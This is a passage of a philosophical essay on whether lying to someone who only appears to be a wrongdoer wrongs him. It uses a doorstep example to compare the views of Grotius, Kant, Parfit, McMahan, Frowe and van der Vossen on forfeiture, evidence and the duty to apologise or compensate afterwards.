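# Lying to people who only seem to be wrongdoers: forfeiture, evidence and AI systems

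## The right to the truth and the people who may lose it

A right to the truth is a hearer's right not to be lied to. Several writers on lying have held that whether a lie is wrong depends on this right, and some have added that a person can lose it by what he does or threatens to do. The standard example is a killer hunting for his victim. On this view the killer has lost the right, so a lie that sends him the wrong way does not wrong him. This reasoning is weaker when the supposed wrongdoer is innocent and only looks dangerous, or when he is sincere but about to do something terrible by mistake. No one who answers strangers can rule these cases out, and AI systems face the problem every day because they answer a great many strangers and cannot verify who is asking.

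One example can carry the whole discussion. Maya is hiding Sam in her house because a man has sworn to kill him. She knows the man's face from a photograph. Someone knocks and asks her whether Sam is there. It might be any of four people:

- (a) The killer. If Maya says yes, he will go in and kill Sam. He is a *wrongdoer*, with no complications.
- (b) Sam's brother, who looks exactly like the killer and whom Maya has never met. He is bringing medicine that Sam urgently needs. He is a *merely apparent wrongdoer*: an innocent person whom the available evidence presents as a wrongdoer.
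- (c) An officer who has good but misleading evidence that Sam is about to murder someone, and who would shoot Sam to prevent it. Maya knows that Sam has planned nothing of the kind. The officer is a *mistaken wrongdoer*: a person who would do wrong because of a sincere and reasonable false belief.
- (d) A prankster made up to look like the killer. He wants to frighten Maya and would then go home. He is a *bluffer*: a person who deliberately appears to threaten harm but does not intend it.

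Maya can't tell the killer, the brother and the prankster apart, and all three ask her the same question. With the officer, she knows who he is and what he will do, and he is the one who lacks a fact.

The killer's version is very old. Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on Kant and lying, traces it to Augustine and to the biblical story of Rahab, who hid two Israelite spies and told the king's soldiers that they had already left. In these stories nobody doubts what the pursuers want. In *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, Timmermann (2025) points out that the murderer traditionally comes openly, with a weapon in his hand, which rules out cases like the brother's or the prankster's. He also retells a children's story from 1792 that is closer to the officer's case. A captain storms in, sword drawn, looking for a servant who he thinks has stolen his dog. The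 servant is innocent and hiding in a locked wardrobe, and the householder talks the captain round. The case most like the brother's is modern and comes from the debate about self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a murderer's innocent identical twin rings a doorbell, hoping to use the phone, and the frightened homeowner takes aim at him.

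### Grotius and Constant

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius arrived at the right to the truth in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), while working out which tricks are lawful in war. Earlier authorities disagreed about lying. Augustine condemned every lie, while Plato and Xenophon allowed lies to enemies. Grotius hoped to reconcile them by narrowing the meaning of "falsehood". In the broad sense, a falsehood is any statement or sign that a hearer can only understand in a way that differs from what the speaker thinks. In the strict sense, which makes it impermissible, it must also conflict with the "existing and continuing right" of the person addressed. Grotius identifies this right as "liberty of judgement". He argues that people who talk to one another tacitly agree to respect it, because otherwise the invention of speech would have been useless.

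The words "existing and continuing" mean that the right has to be in force at the moment of speaking, and Grotius lists several ways for it to lapse, much as a debt can. The hearer may consent to falsehoods, openly or tacitly. Something may take the right away. Or another right may stand against it which, "in the common judgement of all men, is much more cogent". He concludes that a person may say false things to infants, who have no liberty of judgement yet, and to a sick friend who will be grateful afterwards. Maya's case falls under his conclusion about saving an innocent life, where no other means will do and nothing else can divert someone from "a wicked crime". The heading of that paragraph contains the word "perhaps", and a page later he remarks that he takes nothing to be settled. He also refuses to extend the permission to promises, even promises to an enemy, because a promise gives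 the hearer a new right.

Grotius never quite says why the killer has no complaint. The killer may have lost his right to the truth through his own conduct, or he may still have it but Sam's right to live outweighs it. The difference hardly matters for the killer, but it matters a good deal for the brother, because he has done nothing that could forfeit a right and Sam's life does not in fact depend on deceiving him.

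There is also some doubt about what the right to the truth is a right to. Pruss (2020), in *Lying and the right to the truth*, offers two readings. On the first, having a right to the truth about something just means that it is wrong for others to tell you the opposite of what they think about it. On the second, it is a right to know, or to be correctly informed. Pruss takes Grotius to have been trying to rescue an absolute ban on lying, and finds neither reading satisfactory for that purpose. The right to know is clearly too strong for Maya's case, since even the real brother has no right to be told who is in her house. But he plausibly has a claim that she not lie to him about it, so a lie would wrong him in particular, as well as being wrong in general. From here on, "a right to the truth" means this narrower claim.

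Vincelette, in *On the Warranted Falsehood, or in Defense of the Grotian Qualifier*, argues for keeping the clause about the hearer's right in Grotius's definition of lying, against critics who hold that it is always wrong to assert what one believes to be false. But declining to call Maya's answer a lie does not settle whether she may give it. It is simpler to use "lie" in its ordinary sense, for an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and means the hearer to believe, and then ask whom it wrongs.

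Benjamin Constant, the French political writer, gave the idea its best-known form. His *Des réactions politiques* argues that a duty to tell the truth, taken in isolation, would make society impossible, but that rejecting the duty would wreck society too. He therefore looks for an intermediate principle that tells us when the duty applies. He reasons that duties correspond to rights, so where nobody has a right, nobody has a duty. He concludes that truth-telling is a duty "only towards him who has a right to the truth", and adds that "no man has a right to a truth that injures others". This limit depends on the harm the truth would do and doesn't mention guilt, so on its face it applies even to a sincere inquirer like the officer.

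### Kant's reply

Constant had aimed his argument at an unnamed German philosopher who supposedly thought it a crime to lie to a murderer about a friend's hiding place. Immanuel Kant recognised himself, although Timmermann notes that Kant had not previously defended such an absolute duty in his publications. He did so in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). Kant first objects to talk of a right to the truth, because truth is not a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. When a speaker cannot avoid answering, he argues, truthfulness is "the formal duty of a man to everyone" and "makes no distinction between persons". In his view, a liar helps to discredit declarations in general, and with them every right that rests on a contract, so he wrongs mankind even when he wrongs nobody in particular.

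Kant agrees with Constant that a lie does no wrong to the man who unjustly forces the answer. Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door . . . One More Time*, explains that in Kant's philosophy of law nobody has an enforceable claim to what you know. Words alone also take nothing from a hearer, who is free to disbelieve them. The exceptions are lies that damage someone's reputation and lies told to get a contract signed. On this reading, neither the killer nor the brother has a right to Maya's truthfulness that he could forfeit. Any wrong she does by lying is done "in general", not to the man at the door, so it is the same whichever of the four men is there.

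The argument from contracts is weak. It's hard to see how one lie, told to save a life, makes anyone's lease less reliable. Timmermann, who has spent nearly 25 years on the essay, calls the argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and finds it already in a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. Another of Kant's arguments deserves more respect than it usually gets. He imagines that the victim has slipped out of the house unnoticed, so the lie sends the murderer into his path, and he holds the liar answerable for the death. The harm in that case depends on a freak coincidence, but Maya's lie to the brother does harm even though it works exactly as she intends. He leaves with the medicine, and Sam gets worse.

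### Forfeited rights and overridden rights

Grotius's two possible explanations correspond to a distinction that philosophers of self-defence have since made precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out for physical harm. A person is *liable* to a harm when, in the circumstances, he has no right against it. One way to become liable is *forfeiture*, which means losing that right through something one did or threatened to do. Some theorists prefer to say that an attacker never had a right against defensive force, and others extend liability to any burden that a person has a duty to bear, such as a tax bill. Applied to speech, a person is *liable to be deceived* when, in the circumstances, he has no right that others not deceive him, so deceiving him does not wrong him.

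In a *lesser-evil justification*, the person keeps his right, but someone overrides it because much more is at stake. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one workman. The workman has not forfeited his right, so a slight gain would not be enough to justify the diversion, and many people think that someone owes compensation for his death. An attacker who suffers proportionate defensive force has no such claim.

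An appeal to forfeiture looks hopeless in the brother's case, because he has neither done nor threatened anything. He could be liable without forfeiture only if he had a duty to put up with the lie. Perhaps anyone who looks like a killer should tolerate some caution from the people a killer is hunting, but that is a strained thing to ask of him when Sam bears the consequences. A lesser-evil justification would leave his right intact and require a good large enough to override it. Saving Sam's life would be ample, but in this version the lie saves nobody. Neither kind of justification therefore applies on the facts, though at least one seems to apply given everything Maya knows.

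If she lies and later learns who he was, she will surely feel that she owes him an explanation and an apology, which she would never feel towards the killer. This is some evidence that the brother still had his right to the truth when she lied, but it isn't conclusive, because people also apologise for accidents in which they have wronged nobody.

### Wrong by the facts, by belief or by evidence

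In *On What Matters*, the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit defined several senses of "wrong" for cases in which people act without knowing all that matters. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes and discusses these definitions. Each starts from "wrong" in the ordinary sense and changes what we assume. To apply them to Maya, we can assume, contrary to Kant, that she may lie to a real killer.

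An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. Maya's lie to the brother is wrong in this sense. She would have let him in if she had known who he was.

An act is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about the relevant facts were true. Maya believes that she is talking to the killer. If she were, the lie would be fine, so it isn't wrong in this sense.

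For the *evidence-relative* sense, we imagine that we hold the beliefs that the available evidence decisively supports, and that these beliefs are true. An act is wrong in this sense if it would then be wrong in the ordinary one. The man's face matches the photograph and Maya knows of no brother, so the lie is not wrong in this sense either. But suppose that he is holding up a pharmacy bag with Sam's name on it and Maya is too frightened to look. She still believes that he is the killer, but her evidence no longer clearly supports that belief. The lie may now be wrong relative to the evidence, though not relative to what she believes.

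A claim that someone is a wrongdoer "on the available evidence" is also incomplete until we know whose evidence it is. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence available from the evidence available *to her*, and on Maya's doorstep the two can differ. Sam, upstairs, may know that his brother is on the way. The brother has better evidence than anyone that he is no killer, but he may have no idea how he looks to Maya.

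The magazine's discussion also covers whether Parfit needs several senses of "wrong" or only one sense applied to different bodies of information, and concludes that neither option is satisfactory. Maya's problem does not depend on the answer, but it does matter that these are all ways for an *act* to be wrong, while forfeiture concerns whether a particular *person* has a right. Someone could consistently hold that Maya acts rightly on her evidence and still wrongs the brother.

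### Lying, misleading and refusing

So far Maya has had only two options, a true yes and a false no, but in real life she would usually have more. She could mislead the man with a true statement, such as "I saw Sam at the station this morning," which would send him to the station. Or she could openly refuse by saying "I don't tell strangers who is in my house." An *open refusal* is declining to answer or help without pretending otherwise.

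Grotius permits concealment because, he argues, nobody has to reveal everything they know. Within limits, he also permits an ambiguous statement that is true in one of its ordinary senses, even if the speaker expects the hearer to understand it in another. For example, Abraham called his wife Sarah his sister, a word that could then mean any near relative. But Grotius rejects saying "I do not know" while silently adding "so as to tell you", and he rejects ambiguity in contracts, where the other party needs full disclosure. Kant's essay concerns only truthfulness, and lying is different from deceiving. Timmermann repeats Talleyrand's quip that Cardinal Mazarin deceived people without ever lying, while Prince Metternich lied constantly and fooled nobody.

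This affects what a person can lose. The right to the truth, strictly taken, protects a hearer only against lies. If Maya uses a true sentence to mislead the brother into walking off to the station, he has no complaint under that right, although she set out to give him a false belief and Sam still goes without his medicine. Anyone who thinks the brother has a complaint must believe in a wider right against deception.

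A refusal leaves both rights intact. The brother gets no answer, but he has no false belief to act on, and he can leave the medicine on the step or telephone Sam. He can also explain himself, which he would have no reason to do if a lie had convinced him that Sam was elsewhere. Augustine admired a bishop named Firmus, who told the emperor's messengers that he would neither lie nor betray the man he was hiding, and who kept to that under torture. Timmermann describes a harder case that Augustine then considered, in which the pursuers ask about one particular place and a plain refusal to answer can give it away. Augustine advised saying "I know where he is but I will never point it out", which admits knowledge without confirming the location. This may not save Sam from a killer who is willing to search the house. Kant rules out refusal by stipulating that the householder cannot avoid answering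 yes or no, and Varden stresses that without this stipulation Kant's view leaves Maya entirely free to refuse.

Refusing to answer, then, will not always protect Sam, so defenders of forfeiture have to decide whether lying would wrong the man at the door. The brother is a hard case for them because he has done nothing. If people lose the right to the truth only through their own wrongdoing, he still has it, and Maya wrongs him by lying even though everything she knows supports the lie. If he doesn't have it, he lost it because of how he looks. The officer has a clear conscience and good evidence, but a truthful answer would get an innocent man shot. If forfeiture requires guilt, the officer keeps his right, but if it requires only that he is about to do wrong, he loses it without having done anything he could reproach himself for. Does a person lose the right to the truth because of what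 he would really do, because of what the speaker has reason to think he would do, or only because of something he himself has to answer for?

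## The view that only real wrongdoers lose the right

One answer is that only the facts about the man at the door can take away his right to the truth. The killer has lost it because he really is about to kill Sam. The brother still has it, because he isn't going to hurt anyone, and looking like the killer is not something he has done to Maya or Sam. On this view forfeiture is *fact-relative*. Maya's evidence affects how we should judge her, but it doesn't change what she owes the man at the door.

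The clearest argument for this view uses the example of the innocent twin from the self-defence debate. In the original version, as McMahan (2005) tells it in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, the twin's car breaks down in a storm and he knocks on a door to ask for a phone. He doesn't know that his brother has escaped from prison, and the resident mistakes him for the brother and lunges at him with a knife.

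On liability, McMahan asks what a person must have *done* for killing him not to wrong him. The twin has knocked on a door. If he had done the same thing at a house where people knew him, they would have handed him the phone. It is hard to believe that he had a right not to be stabbed at one house and lacked it at the other just because one householder knew less.

This view also gains support from the main rival theories, which agree that the twin is not liable to defensive force because he threatens nobody. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a person becomes liable when he will otherwise violate someone's right, even if he is blameless. McMahan adds that he must be morally responsible for the threat, and others require that he be culpable. These theories disagree about a careful driver whose car goes out of control, and about a picnicker whom a villain pushes off a cliff towards someone lying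 below.

The view has one odd consequence. Suppose the killer arrives disguised as a courier, Maya believes the disguise, and she lies to him about Sam out of mischief. She has behaved badly, but she hasn't wronged him, because he had forfeited his right. In *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*, van der Vossen (2016) describes a similar case involving force, in which you shoot a man who by all your evidence is an actor with a prop gun, and he turns out to be a real killer. Theories that go by the facts imply that you were terribly irresponsible but did not violate his rights. That seems tolerable, since we can think badly of Maya without thinking that she wronged the killer.

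### What the surviving right explains

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a culpable attacker whose victim fights back has no standing to complain, no claim to compensation, and no permission to defend himself. The twin seems to have all three. He could complain about the knife, and he could reasonably expect help with the hospital bill. McMahan reports that most people think the twin may even kill the resident if that is the only way to save his own life, although the resident is acting reasonably.

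The permission to fight back is the most telling of the three. In *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, Lang (2017) explains that liability is supposed to prevent a standoff in which each side may permissibly attack the other. The attacker loses his right, so he can't treat his victim's resistance as a fresh attack and start defending himself against it. If the resident's fear had cost the twin his right, he would be in the same position as that attacker and would have to take the blow. Hardly anyone believes this. (Why the resident should lose protection is a separate matter.)

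All of this applies to Maya's lie, with some adjustment. The brother can say, "You lied to me, and I had done nothing," while the killer could say only that she lied to him. If the lie sends the brother across town for nothing, he has some claim to have his taxi fare repaid. He doesn't need force to resist a lie. He can doubt her, shout up to the window, or ask next door. The killer may not do even these things, since for him they are steps towards a murder.

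Other people's permissions also differ. Suppose a neighbour overhears Maya's lie. If she recognises the brother, she may, and probably should, call across, "He's upstairs, go on in." If she recognises the killer, she must keep quiet.

None of this strictly proves that the brother still has the right, because a person can have some of the three marks without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people whose houses are demolished for a new road are entitled to compensation but may not fight off the bulldozers. It also reports a proposal by the philosopher David Clark that someone who culpably fakes an attack keeps his right against harm and loses only the complaint, the compensation and the rest. But the brother has faked nothing, and he has all three marks. The simplest explanation is that he had a right and Maya acted against it.

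### Wronging someone without being at fault

Even if Maya wrongs the brother, she may not be to blame. In McMahan's terms, someone who acts against a right *infringes* it if the act is justified and *violates* it if it isn't. He says the resident violates the twin's right, because nothing in the actual situation justified using the knife. But he also says that someone who makes this kind of reasonable mistake may have a complete excuse.

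Maya's lie to the brother is likewise unjustified on the facts, but she has the best possible excuse.

Maya also has a justification if we change the story slightly. Suppose the real killer is sitting in a parked car within earshot. A truthful answer to the brother would get Sam killed, and a lie would save him. As long as Sam can survive the delay to his medicine, his life easily outweighs the brother's claim to a truthful answer. Maya then has a *lesser-evil justification*, so she infringes the brother's right without violating it. He would probably forgive her, because he wants Sam alive too. Still, he has done nothing to lose the right, and he has borne a burden for Sam's sake that nobody asked him to accept.

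So in both versions the brother keeps his right and Maya is blameless. But if she learned all the facts, she would do the same again in the parked-car version, while in the original she would wish she had opened the door.

### What Maya owes him afterwards

If the man was the killer, Maya owes him nothing once the danger has passed, not even a call to correct the lie. If he was the brother, she owes him several things, even if she wasn't at fault.

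Correcting the lie is most urgent. Unlike a stab wound, a lie goes on misleading people after it is told, and the person who told it can often correct it in a sentence. As soon as Maya learns who he is, she should tell him that Sam is upstairs. If he has passed her story on to the rest of the family, she should correct that too. In the parked-car version, she should do this as soon as it is safe. If she then stays silent out of embarrassment, she no longer has an excuse, because she is deceiving a man she knows to be innocent.

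Even before she learns the truth, the chance that the man is innocent gives her a reason to check. Sam is upstairs, so she can ask him whether he has a brother. If the man's right to the truth depended on how he seemed to her, she would have no reason to check for his sake, though she might still have one for Sam's.

She also owes him an apology, although she was neither negligent nor malicious. She can acknowledge that he was entitled to a straight answer and she gave him a false one. "I'm sorry, I thought you were the man who wants to kill him" does this well because it includes the explanation. An explanation alone would not acknowledge that the lie happened to him and wasn't just bad luck for them both.

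Compensation is a harder question. A blameless person can owe it for acting against someone's right, as most people think in the case of the trolley and the workman. Tadros, a legal philosopher, also notes that whether someone was liable to a harm can affect the duty to compensate him later. It seems right that Maya should offer to pay for the taxi. But if the brother loses a job because of the wasted afternoon, it is less clear whether she should make up his lost salary, since she did nothing unreasonable.

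McMahan thinks that when a careful driver's car is about to kill a pedestrian, it is fair for the driver to bear the whole harm, because he chose to drive and partly because a death can't be divided. If the two could share the harm, he suggests, the pedestrian might have to accept some of it. Lost wages are easy to divide, so on that reasoning Maya and the brother might split a large loss, at least at first. Both would then have a good claim against the killer, whose threat led to the lie.

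### Frowe's mixed view

On the fact-relative view, Maya should lie to the killer and not to the brother, even when she can't tell which of them is in front of her. Some philosophers think this makes the view useless as advice. In *A Practical Account of Self-Defence*, Frowe (2009) argues that an account of permissible defence must be able to guide a person who faces what looks like a threat to her life. She separates whether the defender may use force from whether the target is liable to it, which the fact-relative view treats as one question. The defender may use force if she reasonably believes that she is innocent and that this person will kill her unless she kills him first. Whether he is liable to that force depends on the facts.

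Many people will find this view's implication for lying natural. Maya may lie to the brother, because she reasonably takes him for the killer. But he isn't the killer, so he keeps his right and is not liable to be deceived.

The guidance argument is weaker than it looks. Steinhoff, in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, points out that a recipe calling for three cups of flour guides cooks well, even though someone might have swapped the flour for a lookalike. It doesn't need to call for "three cups of what appears to be flour." Similarly, if someone tells Maya "you may lie to killers", she will lie to the man she takes to be one, and changing the rule to "you may lie to people who appear to be killers" wouldn't change what she does.

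Steinhoff also challenges Frowe on third parties. Frowe accepts that it is sometimes permissible to kill people who aren't liable, so a police officer who learns only that the target isn't liable still doesn't know whether to step in. This is a difficulty for physical force, because stepping in may mean hurting a defender who is acting permissibly. It matters much less for lies. The neighbour who recognises the brother can tell him the truth without harming Maya, and Maya would be grateful.

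Frowe limits her approach to defence because defence leaves no time to investigate. Steinhoff replies that a mistake kills an innocent person, which seems to call for more care. Maya has no time to investigate either, because the man on her doorstep wants an answer now. But if he had written her a letter, she would have had a week to make enquiries, and "I couldn't tell who you were" would be a poor excuse for lying in reply.

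### Ferzan's mixed view and McMahan's criticism

The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan's 2005 theory, as McMahan (2005) describes it in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, distinguishes what triggers a right of self-defence from the restrictions on how one may use it. The trigger is objective, so the target must actually be culpable. The restrictions, above all that the force be necessary and proportionate, depend on the defender's own beliefs.

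Two cases show why this view is attractive. In one, a woman puts a single bullet in a revolver, spins the chambers, aims at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He kills her, but the chamber was empty. In the other, a man kills an actress whose unloaded gun is part of a play, because he reasonably believes that she is about to shoot him. Ferzan counts the first killing as justified and the second as at most excused, although neither victim would have fired a shot. Unlike the actress, the first woman culpably created the danger of error, so she should bear the harm that results.

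Ferzan's theory would treat the brother like the actress. He isn't culpable, so he keeps his right, and Maya's lie is excusable rather than permissible. This is the main practical difference from Frowe, who would say that Maya was permitted to lie. With the real killer the theory is more generous to Maya. If Sam had already slipped out by the back door, so that her lie was unnecessary, the killer would still have no complaint about it. (A later formula of Ferzan's also covers people who knowingly make themselves look like attackers.)

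McMahan makes three main criticisms. The first is that the theory doesn't achieve one of its aims. Ferzan did not want the law to permit a man with a revolver at his head to defend himself, and then condemn him because the bullet was in another chamber. So McMahan imagines that a villain has tricked the woman holding the gun into thinking she is helping with a psychology experiment that uses a blank. The man sees exactly what he saw in the original case, but the woman isn't culpable. The theory would have to permit his act beforehand and condemn it afterwards. The same problem arises for Maya, because the killer and the brother look the same to her but only one of them satisfies the trigger.

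His second criticism is that once culpability counts even where there is no threat, it is hard to say what it permits. In his example, a would-be murderer keeps firing at you, but you have secretly loaded her gun with blanks. A second gunman then takes aim from a basement window, and you can survive only by shooting the first attacker so that her body blocks the line of fire. She is certainly culpable, but she isn't responsible for the bullet you would use her to stop. McMahan is somewhat inclined to allow the shooting, and admits that he can't find a principled limit on what culpability permits. The parallel worry about lies is that a killer who has lost his right to the truth about Sam may also have lost it about everything else, so that Maya could go on to trick him into buying a worthless car.

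In the third case, a woman is about to give someone a spiteful pinch. He unreasonably thinks that his life is in danger and kills her with a blow to the head. She was culpable, so the trigger is satisfied, and whether he was justified then depends on his beliefs. The theory therefore implies that he was justified, which can't be right. A similar problem could arise with lies. Suppose the caller only wants to shout at Sam over a parking space, and Maya, in an unreasonable panic, tells him that Sam died that morning. The caller's rudeness does not make that lie acceptable.

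These are objections to the way Ferzan combines facts and beliefs. McMahan agrees with her that an innocent target keeps his rights. He concludes that killing the woman with the revolver, like killing the actress, was reasonable but wrong, and fully excused. He grants that this sounds very odd, and blames the standard categories of "justified" and "excused", which he thinks fit such cases badly.

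### Can there be a right without a duty?

Van der Vossen has a more basic objection to Frowe's view, which is that Maya cannot be permitted to lie while the brother keeps his right. If the brother has a right that Maya not lie to him, she has a duty not to lie to him, and so, other things being equal, she may not lie. But on Frowe's view she may. So either Maya has no duty, in which case the brother has no right, or she has one and Frowe is wrong about the permission. If the brother had a right and Maya could lie anyway, van der Vossen argues, his right would have no practical effect.

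The first reply is that someone can have a right that others are justified in overriding. In the trolley case, the workman keeps his right and the bystander keeps the matching duty, even if five lives outweigh it. Van der Vossen can hardly object to this in principle, since he too distinguishes violating a right from justifiably infringing one, and he qualifies every step of his argument with "other things equal".

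This reply works well for the parked-car version, where the lie really saves Sam. It doesn't work as it stands for the original version. Protecting Sam's life would outweigh the brother's right, but the lie doesn't protect Sam's life in that version, and nothing else there outweighs the right.

The talk of overriding fits Maya's state of mind far better if she has doubts about who the man is than if she is certain. If she is certain that he is the killer, she doesn't think she is overriding anything. But she might realise that he could be somebody else, and lie anyway because telling the truth to the real killer would get Sam killed. She is then weighing a right that he may have, and she can tell him so later.

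In the case where Maya is certain, a defender of the mixed view has to say that "duty" and "may" are used in different senses. If we judge by the facts, the brother has a right, Maya has a duty, and the lie is impermissible. If we judge by her evidence, he has no right, she has no duty, and she may lie. Rights and duties match within each sense, and they seem not to match only when we combine the right from one sense with the permission from the other.

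Van der Vossen would not accept this. He thinks a moral theory should tell a conscientious person what to do, and he uses a case about a bomb to argue that what she ought to do must depend on her evidence. He thinks a duty serves no purpose if she can breach it while doing what she ought to do. He adds that the mixed view gives the innocent twin a right against the knife attack but no extra protection, because it allows every act of force that a purely evidence-based view allows.

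The last point is true of the moment when the resident strikes or Maya speaks, but much less true of what comes afterwards. In a case that Frowe and Steinhoff discuss, Alice takes an umbrella from the stand, reasonably believing that it is hers, but it belongs to Betty. Nobody would criticise Alice, but her duty to leave the umbrella alone still matters. It is why she has to hand it back when she finds out, and why a friend who knows whose it is should stop her at the door.

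An evidence-based view can also explain why Maya should correct her lie. She acquires that duty when she learns the truth, just as Alice acquires a duty to return the umbrella, so the duty to correct doesn't decide between the two views. It is harder for an evidence-based view to explain why Maya should be the one to pay for the brother's taxi. If he had no right to a truthful answer when she spoke, the view needs some other reason for her to pay.

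## The view that the speaker's evidence decides

Van der Vossen himself holds that a person becomes liable to defensive force when others have compelling evidence that he threatens someone's rights, even if that evidence is misleading. On his view, the twin whose car broke down therefore has no right against the frightened resident's attack. If the same goes for speech, the brother has no right to a truthful answer from Maya, because everything she knows suggests that he is the killer. Van der Vossen admits that his view is "counter-intuitive and worrying", and says that he used to think it clearly wrong. He changed his mind because of an argument about how people should act when they are unsure of the facts.

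### Uncertain Rescue

The argument starts from a case van der Vossen calls Uncertain Rescue, adapted from an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Annie has evidence that Vince is about to detonate a bomb that will kill at least a hundred innocent people. She could stop him in three ways. One kills only Vince, another also kills five of the innocent people, and the third also kills ninety-five of them. She knows that all three are open to her and how to carry out the one that kills the five, but she can't tell the other two apart and has no time to find out.

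On the facts, the best thing Annie could do is to kill Vince alone. But if she tries, she has an even chance of killing ninety-five people as well, so the gamble costs 47.5 innocent lives on average, against a certain five. It helps to look at this from the side of the people in danger. Suppose there are exactly a hundred of them and nobody knows in advance who would be among the dead. Each then has a 5% chance of dying if Annie accepts the sure loss and a 47.5% chance if she gambles, so all of them would want her to accept it. She would have to be about 95% sure that she had picked out the harmless method before gambling did as well on average. (Van der Vossen doesn't define the right choice as the one with the best average, because of an example about a crowd, but here the two agree.)

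So Annie ought to accept the loss of five lives, although she *knows* that this isn't the best option on the facts. Trying to do what was in fact best would mean gambling, which would be horribly irresponsible. Van der Vossen adds that gambling would be wrong even if she got lucky. He also rejects the reply that she really ought to kill only Vince but has an excuse for failing to, because someone deciding what to do needs a justification, and the prospect of a good excuse later doesn't help. He calls the right choice in light of the evidence the agent's "best bet", a term he borrows from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman.

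Maya could face a choice with the same structure if she had doubts about the man at the door. Suppose he is equally likely to be the killer or the brother. Letting him in is best if he is the brother, but gets Sam killed if he isn't. Lying to send him to another city is best if he is the killer, but if he is the brother, he takes the medicine with him and Sam dies. Suppose that if Maya refuses to answer and keeps the door locked, Sam survives but has a bad night either way, hiding from a killer or waiting for medicine that his brother has left on the step. Maya knows that another option would be better whoever the man is, but she should clearly still refuse. Going by the evidence therefore doesn't always favour lying. In the original story, though, Maya has no doubts, and we can assume that a refusal would give Sam away, so lying is her best option.

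### From "she may" to "he has no right"

In van der Vossen's version of the twin case, Annie is the resident, whom the police have warned about the escaped murderer, and Vince is the twin. If Annie should go by her evidence when there is a bomb, van der Vossen argues, she should also go by it at her front door, so it is false that she ought not to attack him. He then reasons from this permission to the absence of a right. Applied to Maya, the argument goes like this:

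1. Maya should do what a conscientious person would do on her evidence, and a conscientious person could lie to the man at the door.
2. So in lying to the brother, she does nothing that she ought not to do.
3. It is difficult to see how she could wrong him without doing something that she ought not to do. So she doesn't wrong him.
4. If she doesn't wrong him, she breaches no duty that she owes him, and so he had no right against the lie.

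Even with van der Vossen's hedges, the conclusion is very different from the idea that people forfeit the right to the truth by what they do or threaten. The brother has done and threatened nothing, but on this view he loses that right because of what Maya has seen and heard.

In the final formula, a person's being liable to defensive force is part of the defender's "morally best bet" if the defender is justified in believing that the person is about to perform "an objectively rights-violating act" or that the person "has culpably acted in a way that would, if successful, be such" an act. The formula covers only liability, not whether the force is necessary and proportionate.

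The word "objectively" is important. An act counts if it would violate someone's rights and the person would have to refrain from it if he had all the relevant evidence. Maya's beliefs have to be justified, but the caller's own good faith doesn't protect him. The officer who wants to shoot Sam therefore has no right to the truth from Maya, since she knows that Sam is innocent. (Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, looks at the threatener's own evidence instead.)

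The second clause covers people like a hitman who pulls the trigger of a gun that doesn't work. He hasn't violated his target's right to life, and at that moment he can't. Van der Vossen thinks the hitman is liable anyway, partly because he may soon get the gun working. He also argues that if only real threats made people liable, a target who drew her own gun would be threatening a man who wasn't liable, and so would become liable herself. The hitman could then repair his gun and permissibly shoot her, and a calculating killer might even disable his own gun to bring this about. In Maya's case, the clause applies to a killer whose gun she knows has jammed. He has lost his right to the truth even though he can't shoot Sam today.

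Since the formula depends on the defender's beliefs, the same man can be liable to one person and not to another. The brother has no right to the truth from Maya, but he has a right to it from a neighbour who recognises him. If they both tell him that Sam has moved away, only the neighbour wrongs him.

The formula also makes Annie liable to Vince. He knows that he is harmless, so on his evidence she is about to violate his rights. Van der Vossen accepts this and calls the case a tragedy in which each becomes liable to the other through no fault of their own. The twin's permission to fight back had looked like the best sign that he kept his right, but van der Vossen can explain the permission without that right. But this leaves a standoff in which each may attack the other, which liability was supposed to prevent. A standoff of lies is easier to accept. If the brother guesses that Maya is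 deceiving him, he may deceive her in return, perhaps by calling out that he is leaving and then watching to see who comes to the window.

### Correction, apology and the taxi fare

On this view, the brother regains his right once Maya has good evidence of who he is, so she would wrong him if she stayed silent after that, even though her lie did not wrong him.

On this view, the speaker doesn't owe the man she lied to a full apology, because she did him no wrong. She can say "I'm sorry you had that journey" and explain what she thought, but "I'm sorry, you were entitled to the truth" would be false. Many people will find this a little cold, but that doesn't refute the view. In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Bolinger discusses a case in which she thinks the defender wrongs nobody, and warns that feeling prompted to apologise is a poor test of whether someone has violated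 a right.

The brother's taxi fare is a harder problem for the view, but van der Vossen may have a reply. Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, argues that if you may defend yourself against someone who attacks you by mistake, it is hard to see why you may not make him pay afterwards. Suppose you could stop the attacker only by throwing his own money chest at him, with £10,000 inside. If you may do that, it's unclear why you may not take the £10,000 later if you need it to undo the harm. Steel uses this argument to support rights that depend on the facts, but van der Vossen could use it too, because he also lets Vince defend himself.

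But splitting the fare would probably suit his view better than making Maya pay all of it. He thinks it is unfair for Annie to bear the full burden of a mistake that wasn't her fault, and he points out that Vince also made a choice when he knocked.

Maya might also owe something without having wronged anyone. Steel discusses an American case, *Vincent v Lake Erie*, in which a ship damaged a dock during an emergency and the shipowner had to pay for the repair. The legal theorist Gregory Keating, whose book Steel is reviewing, thinks this is fair even though causing the damage was permissible, because the shipowner got the benefit and the dock owner bore the cost. Sam benefits from Maya's caution in a similar way, even when the caller turns out to be harmless. So on this view there can still be a reason for someone to pay the brother, but it can't be the simplest one, that Maya acted against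 his right.

### Does the rescue case support the conclusion?

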